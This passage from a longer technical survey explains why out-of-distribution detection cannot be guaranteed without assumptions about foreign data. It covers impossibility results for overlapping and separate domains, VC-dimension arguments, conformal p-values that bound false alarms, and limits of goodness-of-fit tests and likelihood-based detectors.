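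Fang and colleagues apply this to fully connected neural networks, and to detectors that put a threshold on common scores computed from them. If there is only one familiar class and α is unknown, a single overlapping domain in the domain space makes detection unlearnable for these detectors. The proof does not carry over directly to several familiar classes. When those classes overlap each other, even the best classifier makes mistakes on familiar inputs, so R*_in is above zero. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some of these cases even though D_in and D_out overlap.

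### When the learner knows the share of foreign inputs

In the examples so far, the domains that defeat the learner differ only in α. To test whether not knowing α is the only reason the learner fails, we fix α at 1/2 and tell the learner its value. D_in gives probability 1/2 to each of two inputs, a and b, and D_out puts all its probability on either a or b.

| Rule | Total risk if foreign inputs are at a | Total risk if foreign inputs are at b | Sum of the two excess risks |
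|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Flag only a | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Flag only b | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Flag both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The lowest total risk is 1/4 in both domains. The two excess risks of every rule add up to 1/2, so the learner's worst-case excess risk is at least 1/4. This holds even if the learner knows α, D_in and the fact that there are only two possible domains, because it still doesn't know which of the two inputs is the foreign one.

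Knowing α can help, though. In the same example with a general α, suppose the foreign inputs are at a. A test input is then a familiar copy of a with probability (1 − α)/2 and a foreign copy with probability α, so flagging a is worthwhile only if α is above 1/3. For any smaller α, accepting both inputs is the best rule in both domains, and a learner that knows α can return that rule without seeing any data. If α is unknown, the learner fails again.

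This fits Garov and Chaudhuri's result that knowing the OOD share α can affect learnability only if the domain space is not realizable. In a realizable space, a learner that knows α can aim for a total risk of at most ε·min(α, 1 − α), which keeps both the ID risk and the OOD risk at or below ε. The detector's total risk is then at most ε for every other OOD share as well.

An overlapping domain is never realizable, so this argument does not extend to domain spaces that contain one. Entirely different rules may be close to the best for different values of α, and a learner that does not know α can only guess. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that some spaces with overlap become learnable when the learner knows α. For example, in the domain with the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0.5 to 1.5, a learner told that α is 0.1 can accept everything up to 1.

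However, knowing α does not rescue the total space. Let D_in be uniform on k inputs, let D_out put all its probability on one of them, and suppose that H contains the rules that flag a single input. The rule that flags only the foreign input has a total risk of (1 − α)/k. The learner knows D_in and α but not where the foreign input is. If it accepts m of the k inputs, its total risk, averaged over the k possible positions of the foreign input, is

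[(1 − α)(k − m) + α·m]/k.

For α below 1/2, this average is smallest when the learner accepts everything, and it then equals α. The learner's excess risk is therefore at least α − (1 − α)/k on at least one of the k domains. With α = 0.1 and k = 1,000, the right rule has a total risk of 0.0009, but every learner has an excess risk of at least 0.0991 on some domain. Similarly, for α above 1/2, the learner does best on average by flagging everything. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, k can be arbitrarily large. So for every known α strictly between 0 and 1, no learner can guarantee a lower total risk than the better of two rules that ignore the input, accepting everything or flagging everything.

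Overlap also complicates classification when α is known, because the best detector followed by the best classifier may not make the best system. In an example from Garov and Chaudhuri, α is 0.4, the two familiar classes are equally common, and both classes and the foreign inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The best yes-or-no detector accepts everything because most inputs are familiar. A classifier must then choose one of the two classes and is right 30% of the time, which gives a total risk of 0.7. Flagging everything would give a total risk of 0.6, because foreign inputs are more common than either class.

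### The same result for rankings

The AUC does not depend on α, but different foreign distributions may still call for opposite rankings, so a guarantee can fail when D_out varies. A guarantee does hold on the one-point domain, where every familiar input ties with every foreign input and every score therefore has an AUC of 0.5. One also holds for any single pair (D_in, D_out), because a learner can return a nearly optimal score from its class without looking at the data.

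Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable under AUC over the total space if the class of scores contains one score that ranks some input a above another input b and a second that ranks b above a. They reuse the two inputs from the example with known α, with D_in again uniform on a and b and D_out entirely on one of them.

Suppose the foreign inputs are at a. Half of the familiar inputs are also at a, and these ties contribute 0.25 to the AUC. The other half are at b. They contribute 0.5 if the score ranks b above a, 0.25 if it gives both the same value, and nothing if it ranks b below a. The AUC is therefore 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. If the foreign inputs are at b instead, the AUCs in these three cases are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so any score's AUCs in the two domains add up to 1. The best possible AUC in each domain is 0.75, so the two shortfalls add up to 0.5 and the worst-case loss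 is at least 0.25. A score that gives a and b the same value loses exactly 0.25 in both domains.

Another linear condition explains this. When two OOD distributions share the same D_in, learning is possible only if the best AUC against any mixture of the two equals the corresponding weighted average of their best AUCs. This is necessary because any fixed score's AUC against a mixture is the weighted average of its AUCs against the two distributions, and the same holds for a learner's expected AUC. In the example, an equal mixture of the two OOD distributions is the same as D_in, so every score has an AUC of 0.5 against it. The average of the two best AUCs is 0.75, so the condition fails.

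The same holds for continuous distributions. Let D_in again be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let D_out be uniform on either the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 or the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The best AUC is 0.875 in each case. A score reaches this AUC in the first case only if it ranks the lower half of D_in's interval above the upper half, and in the second case only if it does the opposite. The two AUCs of any single score add up to at most 1.5, so its worst-case loss is at least 0.125.

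Fang and colleagues also show that the best possible ranking orders inputs by the ratio of the familiar density to the foreign density. A learner can estimate the familiar density from its sample, but not the foreign density. Many detectors rank inputs by the familiar density alone. This ranking is the best possible if the foreign density is the same everywhere, but it can be poor otherwise.

### Whether the counterexamples are fair

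The one-point domain can seem artificial, because nobody could detect foreign inputs there and the best detector only guesses whichever kind is more common. Garov and Chaudhuri raise a related objection to how the theory scores detectors. Where familiar and foreign inputs overlap, even someone who knows the domain can't be sure which kind an input is, and a classifier will treat two identical inputs alike regardless of their source. They suggest that a more realistic criterion might require the accepted inputs to have a distribution close to D_in. In the one-point domain, a detector that accepts everything satisfies this perfectly. They also suggest that the loss could depend on where a foreign input lies, since an input deep inside a familiar class may be easy to classify.

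This is a good objection to the one-point domain, but it is weaker against the example with k inputs. With k = 1,000, someone who knew D_out could catch every foreign input and raise a false alarm on only one familiar input in a thousand. A learner given only D_in cannot do this, because even under the alternative criterion it has no way to determine which input to flag.

Researchers disagree about whether overlap is realistic. Fang and colleagues report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), considered it implausible that relevant foreign data lie where familiar data are likely. Fang and colleagues think overlap may occur when the two kinds of data have similar content or style. This harder case is often tested with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with different categories,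 and they call the theory of such tasks an open question. If overlap does not occur in practice, we can remove the overlapping domains from the domain space. But this gives up the distribution-free guarantee, and it is still not enough to guarantee detection over the remaining domains.

The learner is compared with the best detector for each domain, which benefits from knowledge the learner does not have. Supervised learning uses the same comparison and still has distribution-free guarantees, so the comparison alone does not rule them out. Requiring a low total risk instead of a low excess risk would be even harder to satisfy, because no detector can reach zero risk in an overlapping domain.

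We could instead compare the learner with the detector that has the lowest worst-case total risk over all domains. For a known α below 1/2, this detector accepts every input. Its total risk is always α, and no rule can do better when D_out equals D_in. A learner can easily match this risk, but a system could meet that guarantee while missing every input from D_out.

Garov and Chaudhuri also question the focus on the worst case. Researchers don't deliberately pick the hardest domain when they test detectors, so Garov and Chaudhuri expect that more positive results are possible for the average risk over domains. The average depends on how likely each domain is. In the example with a and b at α = 1/2, the average excess risk is 1/4 for every rule if the two domains are equally likely. Averaging helps only if one of them is more likely than the other and the learner knows which. Assuming that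 the learner knows this is also an assumption about foreign data, although a weaker one than ruling out a domain completely.

### Why more training data cannot help

In all these examples, the lower bounds stay the same even if we give the learner an exact description of D_in instead of a sample. Better estimates, larger networks and longer training can improve what the learner knows about D_in, which helps control false alarms, but they do not provide the missing facts about α or D_out.

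In the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, the hard distribution depends on the sample size. This result is stronger in that respect because the same two domains are hard at every sample size. With a and b at α = 1/2, the two expected excess risks sum to at least 1/2 however many inputs the learner draws, so they cannot both shrink to zero. Even universal consistency, which allows the speed of learning to vary by distribution, is therefore impossible over all domains.

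Non-uniform learnability fails for the same reason, even though it sets no limit on the number of draws. The draws look the same whether the foreign inputs are at a or at b, so the learner stops at the same point and returns the same detector in both cases. A single foreign example would be enough to distinguish the two cases, but no number of familiar examples is.

Even a small overlap can keep the learner's excess risk above zero. In the example with k inputs, only a fraction 1/k of the familiar data overlaps with the foreign data. As k grows, this fraction shrinks towards zero, but the lower bound on the learner's excess risk rises.

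## Why keeping ordinary and foreign data apart is not enough

Since overlap makes detection impossible to guarantee, the natural restriction is to forbid it. Fang and colleagues define the *separate space* as the set of all domains in which the supports of D_in and D_out share no points. The support of a distribution is the set of points whose neighbourhoods all have positive probability, so this condition is slightly stricter than forbidding overlap. For example, if D_in is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and D_out is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, both supports contain the number 1. The domain is then outside the separate space, although no region has positive probability under both distributions.

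In a separate domain, the rule that accepts exactly the support of D_in makes no errors of either kind, for every OOD share α and every D_out that the space pairs with this D_in. A learner that knew D_in exactly could return this rule, whereas over the total space exact knowledge of D_in was not enough. Learning can still fail because the hypothesis class H may not contain the rule, or because a finite sample may not reveal the support.

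### When the class is too small

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over the separate space if H meets three conditions:

- The VC dimension of H is finite, counting only whether a rule accepts or flags an input.
- For every input, some rule in H flags it.
- For every number m, some rule in H accepts more than m inputs.

Many classes meet all three, including intervals on a line and the rules that a neural network with a fixed architecture can compute on continuous inputs.

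Suppose a learner chooses an interval, accepts the inputs inside it and flags the rest. Familiar inputs are 1 or 3 with equal probability, and foreign inputs are always 2. Any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2, so the learner must either accept every foreign input or flag at least half of the familiar ones. If it accepts 2 with probability q, its OOD risk is q and its ID risk is at least (1 − q)/2, so one of them is at least 1/3. The excess risk equals the ID risk at α = 0 and approaches the OOD risk as α approaches 1, so a learner that does not know α cannot guarantee an excess risk below 1/3.

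The general proof finds such a domain by counting.

1. Let v be the VC dimension of H. Pick v + 2 inputs that a single rule in H accepts.
2. There are 2^(v+2) ways to label these inputs. By the bound on labellings for a class of VC dimension v, H produces at most 2^(v+2) − (v + 3) of them. For intervals, v is 2, and they produce at most 11 of the 16 labellings of four points.
3. At least v + 3 labellings are therefore missing from H. "Accept all" is not one of them, because of the choice in step 1. "Flag all" may be missing, but at least one other missing labelling accepts some of the inputs and flags the rest.
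4. Let D_in be uniform on the inputs that this labelling accepts and D_out uniform on those it flags. The supports are disjoint, but no rule in H is right about all the inputs.

If some rule in H flags all the foreign inputs, then the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk are both zero, but no single rule achieves both, so the linear condition fails. If no rule flags them all, then for each foreign input, there is a domain with the same D_in where D_out puts all its probability on that input. Some rule flags that input, so a successful learner must flag it with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Because there are finitely many foreign inputs, the learner would eventually have to flag all of them at once, which no rule in H does.

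A similar theorem holds for the AUC. Fang and colleagues assume that for any input, some scoring function in the class ranks it below all other inputs, and that the comparisons "x scores above x′" have a finite VC dimension d. Detection is then not learnable under AUC over the separate space if there are at least (28d + 14)·log(14d + 7) possible inputs. With natural logarithms, this is about 1,470 inputs for d = 10.

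If a class fails on a particular domain, a larger class can succeed there. Pairs of intervals, for example, can accept 1 and 3 while rejecting 2, but they cannot accept 1, 3 and 5 while rejecting 2 and 4. The counting argument shows that any class with finite VC dimension still fails on some other domain.

### When the class contains every detector

Garov and Chaudhuri remove this limit by letting H contain every possible detector. They also tell the learner the value of α and allow non-uniform learning, in which the number of draws may depend on the domain. Detection over the separate space is still not learnable. For every learner that stops with probability 1, some domain gives an expected total risk of at least α(1 − α), although a perfect detector exists for every domain. (Their printed definition of the 0–1 loss has the equality reversed and so counts correct answers. The proofs count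 errors, as usual.)

The proof compares a domain without a gap to domains with a small gap. In the first, D_in is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and all foreign inputs are at 2. In the others, D_in is uniform on the same interval except for a gap of length g, and all foreign inputs are at a single point y inside the gap.

1. Run the learner on the domain without a gap. Since it stops with probability 1, there is a number M such that it stops within M draws with probability at least 1 − δ, for any small δ we choose.
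2. Let p(y) be the probability that the resulting detector accepts y.
3. Cut a gap of length g around y. All of M draws from the whole interval miss this gap with probability (1 − g)^M, which is at least 1 − Mg. Draws that miss the gap have the same distribution as draws from the domain with the gap. On that domain, the learner therefore accepts y with probability at least p(y) − Mg − δ.
4. We choose M before g, so Mg can be as small as we like. Let λ be the learner's highest expected risk over all domains. Accepting y now means missing every foreign input, so α·p(y) is at most λ, and p(y) is at most λ/α.
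5. On the domain without a gap, the detector thus accepts at most a fraction λ/α of the familiar inputs on average. Its total risk is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which cannot exceed λ. Solving for λ gives λ ≥ α(1 − α).

For α = 0.2, this floor is 0.16. Counting both kinds of error on the same domain raises it. Let P be the average of p(y) over the interval. With a tiny gap around y, the expected risk is at least about (1 − α)(1 − P) + α·p(y). Averaging over y gives (1 − α)(1 − P) + αP, which is at least the smaller of α and 1 − α. For α = 0.2, the floor is then 0.2, the same as the risk of accepting everything. As in the total space with a known α, no learner can guarantee a lower risk than the better of accepting everything and rejecting everything.

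A million draws from the whole interval miss a given gap of length 10⁻⁸ with probability 0.99. The learner could detect the gap by drawing more, which non-uniform learning permits, but it cannot determine from its sample whether it needs to, because every finite sample leaves spaces between neighbouring numbers, whether or not D_in has a gap. A learner that kept drawing until it had ruled out every possible gap would never stop on the domain without one. The proof also works if D_out has a density concentrated inside the gap instead of producing a single foreign number.

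Universal consistency is still possible here, unlike in the total space. For example, a learner can accept every number within 1/√n of one of its n training inputs. On any fixed separate domain on the line, both of its error rates shrink to zero as n grows. Each foreign number lies at some positive distance from the support of D_in, so the learner flags it once 1/√n is smaller than that distance. The probability that a new ordinary number has no training input within 1/√n also goes to zero. If the gap has length 0.001 and the foreign inputs are at its midpoint, the learner is certain to flag them once n exceeds four million. But the user cannot tell whether the current sample is large enough, because it contains no foreign inputs on which to measure the miss rate.

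### The conjecture that these gaps refute

Fang and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that if H is agnostically PAC learnable in supervised learning, OOD detection is learnable exactly when the compatibility condition holds. That condition requires, for each D_in, a single rule that is close to the best on every domain with that D_in. If the conjecture were true, finite VC dimension would still be the right limit on the size of a class, and compatibility would be the only extra requirement.

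Garov and Chaudhuri refute it with a very small class of rules. Each rule accepts all numbers from 0 to 1 except one, and flags that number and everything outside the interval. The VC dimension is 1 because, for any number in the interval, one rule flags it and the others accept it, but no rule flags two numbers in the interval.

For the domain space, take all the domains with a gap, but allow only the midpoint of each gap as the foreign input. Each ID distribution then has only one OOD distribution, and the rule that leaves out the midpoint makes no errors. Compatibility therefore holds, with zero risk. (The printed construction needs two small corrections to satisfy the conjecture's premises. It puts some familiar probability on the number 3, which every rule in the class flags, and it allows several foreign points in the same gap, which no single rule can flag.)

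A learner restricted to this class must pick the midpoint exactly. Suppose the gap has a known length and a random position. Any finite sample leaves a continuous range of possible midpoints, so the learner's choice is wrong with probability 1. Its average total risk is α at every sample size. A learner that may return any detector could do better if it were given the length of the gap. But the domain space contains arbitrarily short gaps, so the earlier proof still applies.

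The example shows why VC dimension is less useful here than in supervised learning. A finite VC dimension ensures that a large sample gives accurate estimates of the ID risk for all rules at once. In this class, every rule has zero ID risk on every domain, so even perfect estimates don't help the learner choose between rules. The same problem can arise whenever a learner has only positive examples.

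The other half of the conjecture is false too. In the earlier example, a learner succeeds without compatibility by using its first training input to choose a rule, and the class there also has VC dimension 1.

### A no-free-lunch theorem for detection

One direction of the link between VC dimension and learnability still holds for OOD detection if we use the VC dimension of the domain space instead of the hypothesis class. Garov and Chaudhuri say that a domain space *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some domain has the first part in its ID support and the second in its OOD support. The VC dimension of the domain space is the size of the largest set that it shatters.

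The theorem also requires the space to be *closed under mass shifting*, meaning that if it contains a domain, it contains every other domain with the same two supports, however the probability is spread within them. If such a space has infinite VC dimension, detection is not uniformly learnable over it, even when H contains every detector and the learner knows α.

To prove this, suppose that the learner draws N inputs. Choose 3N inputs that the space shatters, and pick 2N of them at random to be familiar. Let D_in be uniform on these and D_out uniform on the other N. (If the supports contain further points, they get a negligible share of the probability.)

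The sample reveals k different familiar inputs, where k is at most N. Of the 3N − k inputs that the learner has not seen, 2N − k are familiar and N are foreign. All ways of choosing the familiar ones are equally likely given the sample, so the learner has no reason to treat one unseen input differently from another. If it accepts all of them, it misses every foreign input, which costs α. If it flags all of them, it raises a false alarm on a fraction (2N − k)/2N of the familiar data, which costs at least (1 − α)/2. Accepting some and flagging others gives an average of the two costs. The expected risk is therefore at least

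min{α, (1 − α)/2}

on average over the random choice, and so on at least one domain.

For α = 0.2, the two terms are 0.2 and 0.4, so the floor is 0.2. Let N be 1,000. A sample of 1,000 draws then contains about 787 of the 2,000 familiar inputs. A learner that accepts only inputs it has seen rejects every foreign input, but its false alarm rate is about 0.61, which gives a total risk of about 0.49. Accepting everything has a total risk of 0.2, and no learner can guarantee a lower risk from the sample.

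For α above 1/3, the smaller term is (1 − α)/2, which is half the risk of flagging everything. The one half comes from choosing 2N familiar inputs. With 100N, the same calculation gives min{α, 0.99(1 − α)}, so the data barely help for large α either.

The separate space on an infinite set of inputs meets both conditions of the theorem. Garov and Chaudhuri also extend the theorem to distributions with densities. These distributions cannot concentrate on single points, so small disjoint regions replace the 3N points.

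### Why a small VC dimension does not help

The converse of this theorem is false. In the domain space with gaps and midpoints, each OOD support is a single point, so the space cannot shatter two inputs and its VC dimension is 1. Detection is still not learnable in this space, even non-uniformly.

This measure may be misleading because it ignores how complicated the ID supports are. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore give another example, in which the families of ID and OOD supports both have VC dimension 1. The inputs are the positive whole numbers. For each n and each m from 1 to n, there is a domain in which every foreign input is m. D_in gives probability 1/n to every number from 1 to n except m and spreads the remaining 1/n over the numbers above n, with 1/(2n) for n + 1, 1/(4n) for n + 2 and so on. Every ID support thus contains all positive whole numbers except one, and every OOD support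 contains a single number.

Suppose the learner makes N − 1 draws, and let n be 2N and m a random number from 1 to 2N. At least N + 1 of these 2N numbers remain unseen, and m is equally likely to be any of them. Accepting all the unseen numbers adds α to the risk. Flagging them all adds at least (1 − α)/2, because at least N of them are familiar and each has probability 1/(2N). The lower bound on the risk is again min{α, (1 − α)/2}, so detection is not uniformly learnable. Foreign and familiar numbers are at least 1 apart here, so requiring a minimum distance between the supports would not by itself make detection uniformly learnable.

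This example is difficult because every number is foreign in some domain. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a positive result for ID supports of VC dimension 1 when one of those supports is safe, meaning that no domain in the space puts foreign inputs there. The ID and OOD supports within each domain must also be disjoint, and the learner must be able to check which combinations of ID and OOD membership the domain space allows for any two points.

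For example, suppose that familiar inputs range from 0 to an unknown end between 1 and 2, and that foreign inputs lie beyond this end. The interval from 0 to 1 is safe in every domain. The learner can accept everything up to its largest training input, and (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) training examples are enough, which comes to 93 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. In the whole-number example, the familiar inputs in each domain include every number but one, so no number is safe in every domain.

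### Digital inputs are finite

These proofs use infinitely many possible inputs, but a digital image has a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed number of possible values. This difference matters. If H contains every detector, the following guarantees are possible over the separate space.

| Possible inputs | Uniform learnability | Non-uniform learnability | Universal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
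| Finitely many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All whole numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| All real numbers | No | No | Yes |

The memorising learner described earlier succeeds non-uniformly on the whole numbers. If the set of inputs is finite, we can also say in advance how many draws are enough. Each term p(1 − p)^n in the earlier formula for its expected error is at most 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. With K possible inputs, the expected false alarm rate after n draws is therefore at most K/(e·n).

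Fang and colleagues show which sets of rules H make detection learnable when the input space is finite and there is one familiar class. They assume that H contains the rule "accept everything" and, for each input, at least one rule that flags it. Detection is then learnable over the separate space if and only if H contains every rule except possibly "flag everything". If any other rule is missing, it defines a domain on which the learner fails, as in the counting argument.

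Fang and colleagues also prove a theorem about neural networks that covers detectors that put a threshold on common confidence scores. For a suitable network design, detection is learnable over the separate space exactly when the input space is finite. If a design works, larger designs that contain it work too. They conclude that a model needs a large capacity to detect foreign data without further assumptions.

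However, it would need enormous capacity and an enormous amount of data. The no-free-lunch argument applies as long as 3N is at most the number of possible inputs. The table gives the resulting limits for 8-bit greyscale images, with α = 0.2.

| Image | Possible images | Examples with which no learner can guarantee a risk below 0.2 | Examples that are enough for an expected false alarm rate of 1% and no misses |
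|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 256 | 85 | 9,418 |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵³ | 4.9 × 10¹⁵⁵ |

The objection holds for a single pixel, since anyone can collect ten thousand examples, but it fails for an image of only 8 × 8 pixels, which is smaller than most icons on a screen.

The network is also digital, so with W weights of 32 bits each, it can compute at most 2^(32W) different rules. It would need at least about 134 million weights to produce almost every labelling of the 2 × 2 images. For 8 × 8 images, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁵² weights, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

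Without further assumptions, a learner must see images that account for most of the familiar probability before both of its error rates can be low, even though real familiar images occupy only a tiny part of all possible images. Two brain scans almost never match in every pixel, even if they show the same patient on the same day, so a detector that accepts only scans it has already seen would flag practically every new one, however large its training set. To accept a new scan, the learner must rely on its similarity to earlier scans, which is safe only if foreign scans do not lie among the familiar ones.

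## What can be promised without assumptions: false alarms but not detections

A detector's false alarm rate depends only on D_in, and the learner has a sample from D_in. The learner can therefore guarantee a low false alarm rate whatever D_in and D_out are, and a thousand inputs from D_in are enough. *Conformal inference* does this by turning any detector's scores into p-values with a known error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, work out what this method guarantees for outlier detection.

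### A limit on false alarms

The user splits the familiar data in two. One part serves to train a score s, which can be anything from a simple distance to a neural network, with lower scores for inputs that look more unusual. The other part, the *calibration set*, consists of n inputs that play no role in training. The *conformal p-value* of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with a score of at most s(x)) / (n + 1),

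and the detector flags x if p(x) is at most a chosen limit t.

If x comes from D_in, then x and the n calibration inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. This makes them *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the score of x is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to n + 1 (highest). Since p(x) is this rank divided by n + 1, it takes each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 with the same probability, so the probability that it is at most t is no more than t. Ties can only raise p(x), which makes false alarms rarer.

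With 999 calibration scans and a limit of 1%, the detector flags a new scan if at most nine calibration scans score as low or lower. A familiar scan has ten chances in 1,000 of ranking that low, so the false alarm rate is exactly 1%. With fewer than 99 calibration scans, p(x) is always above 0.01, so the detector never flags anything and meets the limit only for that reason.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of D_in, the number of pixels or the quality of the score. Even a score that assigns random numbers meets the limit. But the argument does require exchangeability. If the hospital replaces its scanner, familiar scans may score lower than the calibration scans did, and the limit then no longer holds until someone recalibrates the detector.

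### What the limit averages over

The 1% is an average over both calibration sets and new inputs, but a hospital has only one calibration set. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the true false alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is t(n + 1) rounded down. For 999 calibration inputs and a 1% limit, this is Beta(10, 990), with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a false alarm rate above 1%, and about 7% give one above 1.5%.

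Bates and colleagues therefore construct *calibration-conditional* p-values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, flagging every input whose p-value is at most t gives a false alarm rate of at most t, for all t at once. If a detector flags everything that scores below the i-th lowest of n calibration scores, its true false alarm rate behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. We can calculate upper bounds b₁, b₂, …, b_n that hold for all n sorted numbers at once with probability 1 − δ, and replace each p-value i/(n + 1) with b_i.

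The table shows how this changes the rule for 999 calibration inputs, a limit of 1% and δ = 0.1. The last row uses a correction that Bates and colleagues derive from the generalized Simes inequality.

| The false alarm rate is at most 1% | Flag an input if at most this many calibration inputs score as low |
|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 9 |
| For at least 90% of calibration sets, at this limit only | 5 |
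| For at least 90% of calibration sets, at every limit at once | 3 |

The stricter guarantees cost detections, because a foreign input has to look more extreme before the detector flags it.

A shared calibration set also makes errors on different inputs dependent. This dependence can inflate the error rate of Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, when it is used to test whether a batch contains any out-of-distribution inputs. Bates and colleagues show that with three test inputs for every calibration input, and many of both, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, on average over calibration sets, but a detector that flags nothing also satisfies that limit.

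### Why misses have no such limit

Suppose a detector accepts 99% of inputs from D_in, and let D_out be the distribution of those accepted inputs. The detector then misses every input from D_out. Missing this D_out may not matter, because it is almost the same as D_in, but distributions very different from D_in also fit inside the accepted region, and the detector misses those too.

Suppose the familiar data consist of 1,000 equally likely kinds and D_out produces only one of them. D_in is an equal mixture of the 1,000 possible choices of D_out, so the detection rate averaged over those choices equals the false alarm rate. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch ten kinds every time and miss the other 990, or catch every kind 1% of the time. A better score can change which kinds the detector catches, but the average stays at 1% as long as the false alarm rate does.

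Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, give the general rule. When D_in is known, a detector's worst detection rate over a set of OOD distributions can exceed its false alarm rate by up to the *total variation distance* between D_in and the nearest mixture of those OOD distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Lucien Le Cam had established the rule for distributions with densities relative to one common measure. Larsson and colleagues drop that requirement by also counting certain limits of mixtures. If a mixture equals D_in, as with the 1,000 kinds, the worst detection rate cannot exceed the false alarm rate.

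The rule can also be used to measure how much an assumption about D_out helps. If the familiar interval is again 0 to 1, and foreign inputs are uniform on either 0.5 to 1.5 or −0.5 to 0.5, then every mixture of the two OOD distributions puts half its probability outside the familiar interval, so the distance is 0.5. The detector that flags everything outside the familiar interval achieves this margin, because it raises no false alarms and detects half of the foreign inputs in both cases.

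### Testing many inputs at once

An OOD detector's task is harder because it judges each input separately. Larsson and colleagues give an example in which all observations are either copies of one unknown number between 0 and 1 or independent uniform draws. A test can almost always distinguish the two cases from two observations, but not from one.

In *goodness-of-fit testing*, a statistician tests whether n draws come from a given distribution P₀. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017) explain in *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* that even here, no test has error rates that shrink to zero as n grows, uniformly over all alternatives at a fixed total variation distance from P₀.

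Let P₀ be uniform on d categories, and let the alternative be uniform on an unknown half of them. A test can count pairs of draws that fall in the same category. With a million categories and 10,000 draws, we expect 50 such pairs under P₀ and 100 under the alternative, so the test works well. With a trillion categories, 10,000 draws from either distribution will almost certainly contain no such pairs, so the test fails. For any sample size, the test fails if there are enough categories. Balakrishnan and Wasserman report that the smallest distance a test can reliably detect in the worst case is proportional to d^(1/4)/√n, so the number of draws n must be large compared with √d.

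In *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, Barron (1989) divides the input space into cells, which may become smaller as the sample size n grows. He considers all alternatives whose cell probabilities differ from those of P₀ by at least a fixed total amount. Tests with uniformly exponentially small error probabilities exist exactly when the effective number of cells, meaning the number needed to cover all but a negligible part of P₀, grows no faster than in proportion to n. If it grows faster, a test may still work, but its errors shrink more slowly.

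In *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, Janssen (2000) shows that every test is sensitive to only a few kinds of departure from P₀. He models a departure as a signal in Gaussian noise, with a direction and a strength K. The departure shrinks like 1/√n as the sample grows, so K stays fixed. For any test with false alarm rate t, and any set of mutually perpendicular directions, the detection rates satisfy

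Σ (detection rate − t)² ≤ t(1 − t)(exp(K²) − 1).

For t = 1% and K = 2, the right side is about 0.53. A test designed for one known direction detects a departure of this strength 37% of the time, but no test can reach 20% in more than 14 of the infinitely many perpendicular directions. More data does not change this limit, because the departures shrink as the sample grows. Common tests do eventually detect a departure that stays fixed. Janssen advises finding out which directions a test is most sensitive to and choosing a test whose directions matter in the application. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, is most sensitive to shifts in the median.

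### Scores that hide a difference

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a similar limit for detectors that score one input at a time, even if the score uses exact knowledge of D_in. The proof assumes that the score sometimes gives different familiar inputs the same value, so that with positive probability the score does not determine the input. Some D_out different from D_in then produces exactly the same distribution of scores, so the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUC is 0.5.

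The proof takes inputs that share a score and moves some probability from one group of them to another. This changes the distribution of inputs but not of scores. For example, let D_in be an isotropic two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin, and let the score be its log density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Let D_out be the distribution we get by moving every point to the diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin. The scores have the same distribution under D_out as under D_in, although the two look clearly different in a scatter plot.

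The result shows that every such score has some D_out on which it does no better than chance, and different scores can fail on different distributions. It is sometimes summarised as "no method beats chance", which overstates it. The premise also excludes scores that give every input a different value. For example, if inputs are single numbers and the score is the number itself, any change to D_in changes the distribution of scores. Such a score is still no safer. If every input from D_out lies at the median of D_in, the AUC is 0.5, and a rule that flags only values in the lowest 1% of D_in misses them all.

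Under the same premise, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that there are at least two different OOD distributions that the score cannot distinguish from D_in or from each other. This is a modest extension of the earlier proof, because mixing its D_out with D_in already gives more such distributions. Jaziri and colleagues use the result to argue that one score cannot identify the kind of shift. In their tests on CIFAR-10, standard detectors separated familiar from foreign images well but were much worse at telling corrupted photographs from new kinds of object. They propose combining many measurements from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This can separate more distributions, but the same proof applies to any list of measurements that does not uniquely determine the input.

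### Why generative models rate foreign images as likely

A generative model estimates how probable each input is under D_in, but flagging improbable inputs as out-of-distribution can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, the AUC was 0.097, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

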